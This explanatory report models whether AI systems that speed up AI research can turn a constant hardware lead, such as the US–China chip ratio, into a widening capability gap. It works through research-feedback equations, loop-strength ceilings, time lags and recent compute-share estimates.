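# Can AI-accelerated research turn a fixed compute ratio into a growing AI capability gap?

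## What does it mean for a fixed hardware lead to compound?

A lead in artificial intelligence compounds when being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. The lead in question is usually in hardware. Suppose one developer or country always has five times as much AI computing hardware as its rival, so it can train larger models. If those models then do part of the work of AI research, they may find better training methods, and the next generation's advantage will come from better methods as well as more chips. It is an open question whether this process can turn a constant hardware ratio into a growing gap in what the models can do. This matters for policy because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and supporters of the restrictions often argue that a hardware lead compounds. But the argument applies to any leader (the side with more hardware) and any follower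 (the side with less).

### Compute and what it buys

An AI developer uses computing power, or "compute", for several jobs. Training compute produces a model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs, most of them small and many of them failures, that researchers use to find out which designs and methods work. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or for the developer's own staff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite Josh You's 2025 estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments using the other 90%. Inference matters to the compounding argument because every extra copy of an automated researcher occupies chips that could have served customers or trained a model.

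Besides adding hardware, researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less of it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when that requirement halves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match it by a factor of 700. The estimates they collect of the annual gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the main phase of training in small models, to tenfold, for the whole process.

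Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer trains on 100 units of compute with algorithms three times as efficient as last year's, it gets the result that would have required 300 units last year.

Suppose the leader trains on 500 units of compute and the follower on 100, and both start with an algorithmic efficiency of 1. Over the next year, both triple their hardware. In the baseline case, both also get algorithms that are three times as efficient. In the compounding case, the follower's algorithms still improve threefold, but the leader's improve sixfold because its better models have sped up its research.

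| | Training compute (leader / follower) | Algorithmic efficiency (leader / follower) | Effective compute (leader / follower) | Ratio of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 500 / 100 | 5 |
| After a year, baseline | 1,500 / 300 | 3 / 3 | 4,500 / 900 | 5 |
| After a year, compounding | 1,500 / 300 | 6 / 3 | 9,000 / 900 | 10 |

The hardware ratio is 5 in every row. All of the movement in the last column comes from algorithms.

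### The gap without feedback

In the baseline row, both sides always have equally good algorithms and devote the same share of their hardware to training, so their effective-compute ratio always equals their hardware ratio. The absolute difference grows from 400 units to 3,600 in a single year, but this happens whenever two unequal quantities grow at the same rate.

Translating a ratio of compute into a difference in capability requires a scale for capability. The most convenient is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) are poor measures over long periods because new models soon score close to 100% on them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each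 AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some benchmarks, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one.

The ECI is a rescaled version of this. It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. Ten points is therefore half the distance between those models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls almost exactly halfway between them on the original scale of Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues also found that a model's capability on their scale predicts how long a task it can manage, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By their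 conversion, ten ECI points correspond to tasks between four and five times as long.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold (*e*-fold) increase in compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. A fixed fivefold compute advantage therefore gives a lead of a little over 10 points, and that lead stays constant as long as the two sides differ only in hardware. A 20-point lead from hardware alone would require more than twenty times the follower's compute.

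The argument relies on the slope, but the estimate is uncertain, partly because compute figures for models released since 2024 are scarce. The calculation also assumes that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as an equal gain in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms have improved faster at large scale than at small. If so, the side that trains larger models gains more from the same discovery, and even the baseline slightly favours the leader. Epoch AI has also since changed the statistical method behind the index; a notice on its *Our latest work* page announces a move to a Bayesian model in November 2026. The 10-point figure is therefore approximate, but good enough to show what kind of gap a hardware ratio of 5 produces.

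### Ratio, points and months

A gap between two developers can be a ratio of effective compute, a difference in index points, or a time lag, meaning how long after the leader the follower reaches the same capability. These are different quantities, and a good part of the disagreement about compounding comes from people treating them as one quantity in different units.

In the baseline example, each side's effective compute grows ninefold a year, which is worth about 14 index points. This happens to match Epoch AI's finding that the best available models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. The follower starts at 100 units and needs about nine months to reach 500, where the leader started. The gap can therefore be expressed as a ratio of 5, a difference of 10 points or a lag of about nine months.

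If AI tools now double the pace of progress, in points per year, for both sides, the ratio is still 5 and the difference is still 10 points, but the lag drops to four and a half months. The follower looks much closer even though the capability gap hasn't narrowed. A similar speedup has already happened. In an analysis reaching back to 2021, Epoch AI found that frontier progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. A steady 10-point gap would have meant a lag of fifteen months at the old pace and eight at the new one.

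Conversely, if the lag stays at nine months but the pace of progress doubles, the difference grows to about 21 points and the ratio to 25, because twice as much progress now happens in nine months.

The ratio and the gap in points can also diverge, though less easily, since the slope of the index would have to change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which it would. AI systems become very good at optimising algorithms, a narrow task where a computer can check the answer, without improving as fast at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. A leader could then accumulate effective compute, as measured on narrow tasks, while its lead in broad usefulness barely grew.

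### The claim that leads compound

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security points out in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that developers can use their own models before anyone else does, and that they use them for experiments and for tuning the next training run. More compute allows more experiments, longer ones, and more synthetic data, which is model-generated training material. Egan concludes that these advantages are "likely to generate a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development" that other nations will find increasingly hard to break into. She expects the gap between the United States and China to widen if technical trends continue and export controls have a greater effect.

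Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and from there into a durable lead. The paper calls algorithmic improvements a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Discovering them takes experiments, experiments take compute, and this feedback gets stronger as models do more of the research. In the more favourable of the paper's two scenarios, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and the lead is still growing.

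Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories discussed in its paper, and the paper gives no estimate of how strong the loop is. In the paper's second scenario, Chinese developers stay within a few months of the frontier despite weak domestic chip production, because they get American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres and copy American models. By Anthropic's account, therefore, the follower's access to the leader's chips and models can limit the gap, however strong the loop is.

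In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, warns that a company whose research accelerates could end up with internal models far ahead of anything the public can use, and with a great deal of power as a result. Its estimates of the gap between countries are modest. IFP associates a roughly tenfold American compute advantage with a lead of about eight months, and expects that pushing the advantage well past a hundredfold would add several more months. That is close to the result without any feedback, where each further tenfold adds the same number of points and, at a steady pace, the same number of months. If the lead compounded strongly, the extra compute ought to add more time than that.

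Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a mathematical study of possible runaway AI progress. In it, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions in passing that one danger of AI systems that improve AI systems is "widening the capability gap" between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. This is the fixed-lag case from above, which requires only that progress accelerates and the follower stays equally late. A follower with identical chips and a constant six-month delay would still fall further behind in capability. Ord's point could therefore be right even if Egan and Anthropic are wrong about hardware.

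All of these accounts have to deal with the fact that the follower has a feedback loop too. Its models also speed up its research, but with a fifth of the leader's hardware. For the capability ratio to grow, the leader's capability has to grow by a larger percentage than the follower's over the same period. It is not obvious that more hardware in the same kind of loop will sustain that faster growth, because this depends on the mathematics of the loop.

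### The case that leads erode

But technological leads tend to erode, because followers can avoid the pioneer's dead ends. Egan acknowledges this, writing that it is "much easier and cheaper to follow a trodden path", and adds that data and algorithms spread fast and are hard to govern. Ideas can spread through published papers, engineers who change jobs, or distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one at a fraction of the original cost. The term "leakage" covers all of these routes, as well as theft.

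Suppose a follower has a fifth of the leader's compute and no hardware growth, but has access to every algorithmic advance. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the follower can reproduce the leader's current model in about eighteen months. At the tenfold annual rate that IFP considers a minimum, it needs about eight months. Faster research does not obviously help the leader in this case, because it also gives the follower more advances to copy.

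The follower may not have to build its own automated researcher. Leading developers sell access to their models, and Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own research. If the best automated researcher in the world is for rent, the leader's models accelerate research on both sides. The leader's remaining advantages are that it can afford to run more copies and that it has each new model months before the model goes on sale.

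A follower can also take a different technical path from the leader. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas observes that China came to dominate electric vehicles without mastering the combustion engine, and that Huawei overtook established telephone-equipment makers by going straight to internet calling. He thinks China may look for AI methods that need far less compute. The analogy is limited because neither challenger faced an embargo on its main input during its rise. Harithas himself expects sheer scale to favour the United States if current trends last.

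Another objection concerns institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will spread only as fast as people and institutions change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is hard to reconcile with a leader pulling far ahead. Their thesis about institutions concerns AI's impact, not the distance between two developers' models. If they are right, though, a lead in index points may matter less than its holder hopes, because a country that uses slightly weaker models well could get more from them than a rival that adopts better ones slowly.

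In AI research, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can verify success and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt whole research projects, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. IFP cites a contrary result from Anthropic, whose models beat two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, so whether AI can do open-ended research is far from settled. This matters for compounding because, if people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, the leader's extra copies of an AI researcher will spend much of their time waiting for human decisions.

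### What has to be true

A constant hardware ratio can produce a growing capability gap only if four conditions hold. First, AI must speed up AI research substantially, and by more as the models improve. Second, the effort needed for each new algorithmic improvement must not rise so fast that it cancels out the added research effort. Third, hardware must not cap the speed-up, as it would if a thousand automated researchers had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Fourth, the leader's advances must not reach the follower quickly, because an algorithm that both sides have adds nothing to the leader's relative advantage.

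## When does a constant compute ratio produce a growing gap?

A small mathematical model shows when the gap keeps growing between a leader and a follower that runs the same feedback loop on less hardware. The model assumes that research works the same way for both sides, that the compute ratio k (the leader's AI computing hardware divided by the follower's) stays constant, that none of the leader's advances reach the follower, and that chips for experiments never run short. The two remaining variables are how strongly better AI speeds up research and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

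### The research equation

Most recent models of AI-driven research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, the combined input from people, compute for experiments and AI systems that do research. The constant δ only sets the units.

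The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, accounts for duplicated effort. Teams working in parallel sometimes make the same discovery, so progress increases less than proportionally with effort. If λ is 0.5, a developer needs four times the effort to double its pace of progress.

The exponent β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β), which falls as A rises. If β is 1, a developer that has doubled its algorithmic efficiency gets half as much percentage growth from the same effort. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

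Tadepalli also integrates the equation, which turns a statement about speed into one about accumulated work:

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫R^λ dt

A₀ is the efficiency at the start, and the integral is the sum of all research effort since then, discounted for duplication. Once the integral is much larger than the starting term, doubling research effort throughout multiplies A^β by 2^λ, and so multiplies A by 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

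The results for two developers that follow are algebra from this equation, not findings from the literature.

### Two developers without feedback

Suppose first that AI does no research and that research effort is simply proportional to hardware, so R = C. (C stands for compute from here on, not for a capability score.) The leader has k times the follower's hardware at every moment, so its integral is always k^λ times as large. If X is the follower's accumulated term, then

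follower: A^β = A₀^β + X

leader: A^β = A₀^β + k^λ X

At the start, X is zero and the two right-hand sides are equal. As X grows, the starting term becomes negligible and their ratio approaches k^λ, so the ratio of algorithmic efficiency approaches k^(λ/β) = k^r. If the leader has five times the hardware and the return r is 1, the efficiency ratio levels off at five.

The gap stops growing because the leader has already made the discoveries that the follower is working on, and its next ones are harder by an amount that depends on β. When the leader's algorithms are k^r times as efficient as the follower's, this extra difficulty exactly cancels the leader's extra research effort, and both sides improve by the same percentage each year.

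### Adding the feedback

Now let better algorithms raise research effort:

R = C × A^s

The exponent s is the research response, meaning the percentage rise in research effort that follows from a one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency. In the simplest case, s = 1. Ord explains why in his paper for Forethought. Once AI can do the research, the amount of AI labour equals compute (C) times efficiency (A), because halving the compute that each automated researcher needs lets the same chips run twice as many. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more cautious version, which combines cognitive labour, with an exponent α, and compute for experiments, with an exponent 1−α. Better algorithms multiply the labour but not the experimental compute. If hardware supplies both, the formula reduces to C × A^s with s equal to α, which is below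 1.

Putting the new R into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1−β+λs)

This is the equation from before, except that β has become β − λs, or β(1 − rs). Feedback works as though ideas were getting harder to find more slowly. As long as β(1 − rs) is positive, the same steps lead to the same kind of result, with a higher ceiling. The ratio of algorithmic efficiency rises towards

k^(r/(1−rs))

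The product rs is the loop strength. It appears in the denominator because the leader's algorithmic advantage feeds back into its research. The leader's hardware first gives it an algorithmic advantage of k^r. Better algorithms then raise its research effort by a further factor of k^(rs), which improves its algorithms by another factor of k^(r × rs), and so on. Each round's exponent is rs times the previous one, so the exponents form a geometric series, r(1 + rs + (rs)² + …), which sums to r/(1−rs) if rs is below one and has no finite sum otherwise.

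The leader also trains on k times as much compute, so the ratio of effective compute is k times the algorithmic ratio. The ceilings below assume a fivefold hardware lead and r = 1.

| Research response (s) | Loop strength (r × s) | Ceiling on algorithmic ratio | Ceiling on effective-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 3,125 | 15,625 |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | none | none |

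Using the slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for the Epoch Capabilities Index, an effective-compute ratio of 25 corresponds to a gap of about 21 points, and a ratio of 125 to about 31. Hardware alone, with both sides using the same algorithms, gave a gap of a little over 10. In the middle case, where AI contributes heavily to research, the gap is therefore about 21 points larger than the gap from hardware alone. About half of that increase would appear even if AI contributed nothing, because the leader runs more experiments and keeps the results to itself. Growth in the leader's advantage from 10 points to 20 would therefore not show that its models were speeding up its research.

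Small changes in loop strength also have a very large effect on the ceiling when loop strength is near one. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the algorithmic ceiling from 3,125 to almost ten million. Nobody can measure r and s precisely enough to tell those two cases apart, so the useful distinction is between a loop strength well below one, which gives a moderate ceiling, and a loop strength close to or above one.

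### How long the widening lasts

A gap that will eventually level off can at first look like one that will keep growing. Suppose the two developers start with identical algorithms, both expand their hardware 3.3-fold a year, and the follower is already improving at its long-run pace. Suppose also that r = 1 and there is no duplicated effort (λ = 1). Without feedback, the leader's algorithms are 3.8 times as efficient as the follower's after one year and 4.9 times after three. With s = 0.5, they are 14 times as efficient after one year and 24 times after three, so most of the widening happens in the first year.

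Duplicated effort slows the widening. If λ and β are both 0.5, the return is still 1 and the ceilings are still 5 and 25. But after one year the ratios are only 2.4 and 5.9, and after three they are 4.1 and 17. An observer would need to watch for several years, and check whether the widening slows, to tell a ceiling from unlimited growth.

Another check on the model is to compare the algorithmic progress it implies with existing estimates. Once the ratio has reached its ceiling, both developers' algorithms improve at r/(1−rs) times the growth rate of hardware. If hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 3.3-fold a year for s = 0, 11-fold for s = 0.5, and about 390-fold for s = 0.8. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collect is tenfold, so the 3,125 in the table implies much faster algorithmic progress than any of their estimates. Progress could still become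 that fast, since AI did little of the research in the years those estimates cover.

### Loop strength of one or more

When rs equals one, each gain in efficiency raises research effort by exactly enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next gain. The growth rate therefore no longer falls as A rises and depends only on hardware. The leader's growth rate stays k^λ times the follower's for as long as the process continues. If k is 5, λ is 1, and the follower's algorithms double in efficiency once a year on fixed hardware, the leader's double five times a year, and the ratio between them grows 16-fold a year.

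Above one, growth speeds up by itself. A then reaches infinity at a finite date, and on fixed hardware the leader gets there in 1/k^λ of the time the follower needs. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. He also argues that the equation leaves out the time a developer needs to build one generation of AI and put it to work on the next. Growth can only approach a vertical line if that time shrinks towards zero. His correction changes how explosive the process is, but it doesn't restore a ceiling on the ratio of the leader's A to the follower's, because that ratio grows without limit even if both grow exponentially at different steady rates.

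The same threshold determines whether progress can accelerate with hardware and staff held fixed. In this model, then, a fixed hardware ratio can produce an unlimited gap if and only if a software intelligence explosion is possible. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of one, and s is even less certain.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to national economies. It first assumes that countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology. If all economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that is eight times the size of another stays eight times the size. If growth instead gets faster as an economy gets larger, that ratio rises until the larger economy produces nearly all of the world's output. The essay describes its conclusions as speculative and lists the copying of technology as the most convincing objection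 to them.

In the economic model, the countries differ only in where they start, so exponential growth keeps the ratio between them constant. In the research model, the leader also has a permanently larger input, so the ratio grows without limit even if growth on a fixed amount of hardware is only exponential.

### The same gap measured in time

The model has a simpler form if both sides' hardware keeps growing. Let it grow at a continuous rate g, which is ln 3.3, or about 1.19, for hardware that multiplies by 3.3 each year. The follower will then have the leader's present hardware after a delay of

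ln k / g

because growing for that long multiplies its hardware by exactly k. For k = 5 and 3.3-fold growth, the delay is 1.35 years, or 16 months.

The follower's algorithms lag the leader's by the same 16 months as its hardware. If the follower's hardware and algorithms both match what the leader had 16 months earlier, it will make the same improvements in the same order and at the same speed, because the same equation governs both developers. When the loop strength is below one, they settle into this pattern wherever they start, because the effect of their starting positions fades. If they start with identical algorithms, the algorithm lag is shorter at first and grows towards 16 months.

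This argument doesn't depend on Jones's exponents. As long as each developer's progress depends only on its own algorithms and hardware, the follower retraces the leader's path with the same delay, even if progress slows down, speeds up or changes character when AI takes over a new part of the research.

The capability gap is therefore the progress the leader makes during the delay. Without feedback, the example implies progress of about 15.5 index points a year, so the 1.35-year delay produces a gap of 21 points. With s = 0.5, progress is about 23 points a year, and the same delay produces a gap of 31 points. The ceiling formula gives the same gaps.

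A constant lag produces a widening gap exactly when progress accelerates. If progress is steady, the gap stays the same size, however fast the progress is. The acceleration can have any source. For example, a hardware boom that raises both sides' growth rates will widen the gap in points for a while, even if AI plays no part in research.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) illustrates this with a bicycle race. A rider thirty seconds behind the leader on flat road falls further behind in metres when the leader starts downhill, although the gap in seconds stays the same. The essay is about poor countries that adopt AI years after rich ones, but the lag has the same form as the one here. If machines are ten times less cost-effective relative to labour in a country than at the frontier, and their cost halves every three years, that country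 adopts them about ten years later. The essay adds that such a gap closes if the boost from AI fades, because the frontier slows first while the follower is still growing quickly.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how a constant time lag can produce a growing capability gap when progress accelerates. Gan's scale runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1, but covers the second half of the scale in only about the last three. By Gan's equation, a follower six months behind starts 0.06 below the leader. If it stayed exactly six months behind, it would be 0.71 below when the leader reached 1. The inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan's own follower also does not hold a constant lag, because it absorbs some of the leader's advances.

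The earlier baseline, with shared algorithms and threefold hardware growth, gave a lag of nine months for the same hardware ratio. If the follower must make every discovery itself, the lag at that growth rate is almost 18 months. The lag doubles because algorithms supply half of the progress in that example, and the follower no longer gets that half at the same time as the leader.

The lag also depends on how fast hardware grows. A fivefold ratio is 2.3 doublings, so the follower lags by 2.3 times the hardware doubling time. The 3.3-fold figure corresponds to a doubling every seven months. More recent data show slower growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the annual rate in 2023 was roughly sixfold. If total hardware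 keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the lag from a fivefold ratio rises to 21 months. The ceiling in index points stays the same, because progress slows in the same proportion as the lag lengthens.

If hardware stopped growing, the follower's lag in time would keep increasing. The follower would take k^λ times as long as the leader to make the same progress, so with k = 5 and λ = 1 it would take five years to do what the leader did in one. The ratio of effective compute would still level off at its ceiling if the loop strength were below one.

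Gan considers the opposite case, in which two countries pause AI development while their hardware keeps growing. The gap stays fixed during the pause, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months at the start to under six months after two years, because the follower would restart with far more compute.

### What the model leaves out

A developer cannot hire experienced researchers in proportion to its chips, but R = C × A^s in effect assumes that it can. If hardware and staff each contribute to research effort with an exponent of one half, and both developers have the same number of staff, a fivefold hardware lead produces only a 2.2-fold lead in research effort. With r = 1, the ceiling on the algorithmic lead then falls from 5-fold to 2.2-fold without feedback, and from 25-fold to 5-fold with s = 0.5. The corresponding gaps fall from 21 to 16 index points and from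 31 to 21. If staff numbers grow as fast as hardware, the lag shortens from 16 months to about a year.

People could be a harder constraint than that. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many interdependent tasks, and AI can perform only some of them. As automated work becomes abundant, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, and more chips don't raise it until AI learns to do more of those tasks. The hardware ratio then stops affecting research speed. Two developers with equal staff and a weak feedback loop would drift towards equally good algorithms, and the leader would keep only its fivefold advantage in training compute. However, Tadepalli's calibration suggests that slow efficiency gains are more likely than human-only tasks to prevent runaway progress.

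Tadepalli also objects that equations of this kind treat the quantity and quality of researchers as interchangeable. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few excellent automated researchers can do what many mediocre ones can't, the leader gains from having the better model as well as from running more copies.

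Cunningham and colleagues allow for part of this. In their model, training compute, like better algorithms, makes AI more capable and so more useful in research. Adding this effect to the two-developer comparison changes the exponent of the ceiling from r/(1−rs) to r(1+s)/(1−rs). With r = 1 and s = 0.5, the ceiling on the algorithmic ratio rises from 25 to 125, and the gap rises from 31 index points to about 42. Larger models need more compute to run, which offsets some of this gain. The threshold is still a loop strength of one.

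Jones's equation also sets no limit on how efficient algorithms can become. Davidson and Houlden add one by lowering the return to research a little with each doubling of software, until the return reaches zero. They put the limit somewhere between 6 and 16 factors of ten beyond the point at which AI fully automates AI research, though they say these figures involve a lot of guesswork. A limit that distant would hardly affect the moderate ceilings in the table. But if the loop strength is above one, the leader's algorithms improve rapidly and then stop at the limit. Once the follower's algorithms reach it too, the effective-compute ratio returns to 5 because both have equally good algorithms.

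So even an explosive loop produces only a temporary gap if there is a limit to reach. The gap could be enormous, and its duration would depend on the lag. Suppose the two developers begin with identical algorithms and the leader takes six months to get close to the limit. With 3.3-fold hardware growth and no duplicated effort, the follower gets there about ten months after the leader. A developer with far superior AI could do a great deal in ten months, including stopping the follower from ever catching up, but the equation doesn't account for this.

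A measure with a maximum score can similarly hide a gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out an argument that capability gaps may shrink on any such measure, even while effective compute diverges, because the follower eventually joins the leader near the top of the scale. A shrinking gap on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the leader's advantage has stopped growing.

Finally, the table assumes that both developers start with equally good algorithms. Below a loop strength of one, a head start in algorithms makes no difference in the long run. Two developers with identical hardware converge even if one begins far ahead, because the leader's next discoveries are harder. At exactly one, the head start persists as a constant multiple. Above one, it grows, so a small early advantage in algorithms can become decisive, even for a developer with fewer chips.

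In the model, when the loop strength is above one, the follower reaches any very high level of efficiency before the leader if its algorithms start out more than k^(r/(rs−1)) times as efficient as the leader's. For k = 5 and s = 1, that factor is 25 when r = 2, but more than 15,000 when r = 1.2, which is only just above the threshold. A hardware lead is therefore hardest to overturn when the loop is barely self-sustaining. As the loop gets stronger, the follower can overturn that lead with a smaller early algorithmic breakthrough.

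## Which compute ratio matters, and does it stay fixed?

The ratio k in the model compares two developers, but most figures in the debate over chip exports compare two countries. A country's total includes chips that rank social-media posts or serve chatbots, and chips spread across companies that keep secrets from each other. Most of these chips don't contribute to the leading developer's research. The feedback loop runs inside a single project, where people and AI systems share unpublished methods, so k should compare the research compute of each country's leading project.

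### From countries to projects

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a national ratio of 5. It then imagined China pooling two-thirds of its chips, or 10% of the world's, in one national project. American chips would stay divided among competing companies, and the largest American project would have 15 to 20% of the world total. The ratio between the two countries' leading projects would then be between 1.5 and 2.

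The table gives the capability gap for several compute ratios, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last two columns are the long-run ceilings from the two-developer model, with a return to research of 1 and no leakage.

| Compute ratio | Where such a ratio might arise | Both sides share algorithms | Separate algorithms, no feedback | Separate algorithms, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
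| 1.5 | 15% of world compute against 10% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 20% against 10% | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | US and Chinese totals in 2024 | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| 10 | 10% against 1% | 15 | 30 | 45 |

With a project ratio of 2, even a moderate feedback loop gives the leader only a slightly larger gap than it would have with a ratio of 5, no loop and shared algorithms. If hardware grows 3.3-fold a year, ratios of 1.5 to 2 put the follower four to seven months behind. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China is three to six months behind, but it also steals American algorithms and models.

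The scenario assumes that China quickly pools nearly all its compute and that the United States pools very little. If neither country pools, the project ratio can exceed the national one. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI at 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute in 2025 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek at barely 1%. A national ratio of 5 can therefore mean a project ratio of 1.5 or 10, depending on how much each country pools its chips.

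*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, explains why a country with far fewer chips can still field a competitive model. It compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or experiment much with new ones. The commentary put the national shares of compute at 77% and 12%.

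### The newest figures

The most recent national estimate puts the ratio slightly higher, at about 7. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute deployed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI derived these shares from customs records and production data, and last updated the data on November 12, 2026. The AI Futures Project used a different method and period, so the difference between its 5 and Epoch AI's 7 does not show that the ratio has risen.

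Estimates for individual developers are slightly older. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

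Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That puts the total at roughly 2 million, so OpenAI alone used almost as much compute as there was in all of China. If China had pooled two-thirds of its chips, OpenAI would have had only about 1.3 times as much compute as the national project. But Chinese compute was spread over many companies and uses, and the explorer covers no Chinese developer, so the ratio between the leading laboratories is much less certain than the national one.

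Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, all in Huawei's own Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, this is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger held 19,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and is projected to hold 141,000 in early 2028. We can infer little about k from comparing single sites, however, because a developer can use several at once and can rent chips abroad.

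### How developers divide their compute

Two developers with equal hardware can have very different amounts of research compute, because each decides how many chips to reserve for customers. If a leader has twice the follower's hardware but uses half of its chips for research, while the follower uses 80%, the leader has only 1.25 times the follower's research compute.

The best-documented example is OpenAI's 2024 budget. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about $500 million of the $5 billion spent on research compute, or about 10%. The rest paid for synthetic data and basic research as well as experiments. Epoch AI has since noted the same pattern at other laboratories.

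OpenAI's compute has since shifted toward customers. Research had the larger share in 2024, but the split was about even in 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so its research compute still grew, but more slowly than the total. Revenue from a popular product helps buy more chips, but serving its customers also uses some of them.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will shift compute back towards research once AI can do much of that research. It projects that experiments will use 35% of the company's compute, synthetic data 20%, and running the AI researchers only 5 to 10%. A developer that raises its research share from 50% to 65% gains 30% more research compute without buying more chips. If its rival does not do the same, k also rises by 30%.

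The split also means k in the model stands for two ratios. The research ratio determines the gap in algorithmic efficiency, and the training ratio multiplies that gap. Suppose a follower concentrates enough chips to match the leader's final training run but has only a third of the leader's research compute. With r = 1 and s = 0.5, its algorithms end up one-ninth as efficient as the leader's and its models about 14 index points behind. RAND's flagship product would not stay competitive for long unless the follower could copy the leader's methods.

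### Revenue and the economic loop

The model so far assumes that AI progress cannot affect how fast hardware grows. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model of an economy, better technology in one sector raises research productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so the software loop does not have to cross the threshold alone. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and 5% of tasks automated in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years.

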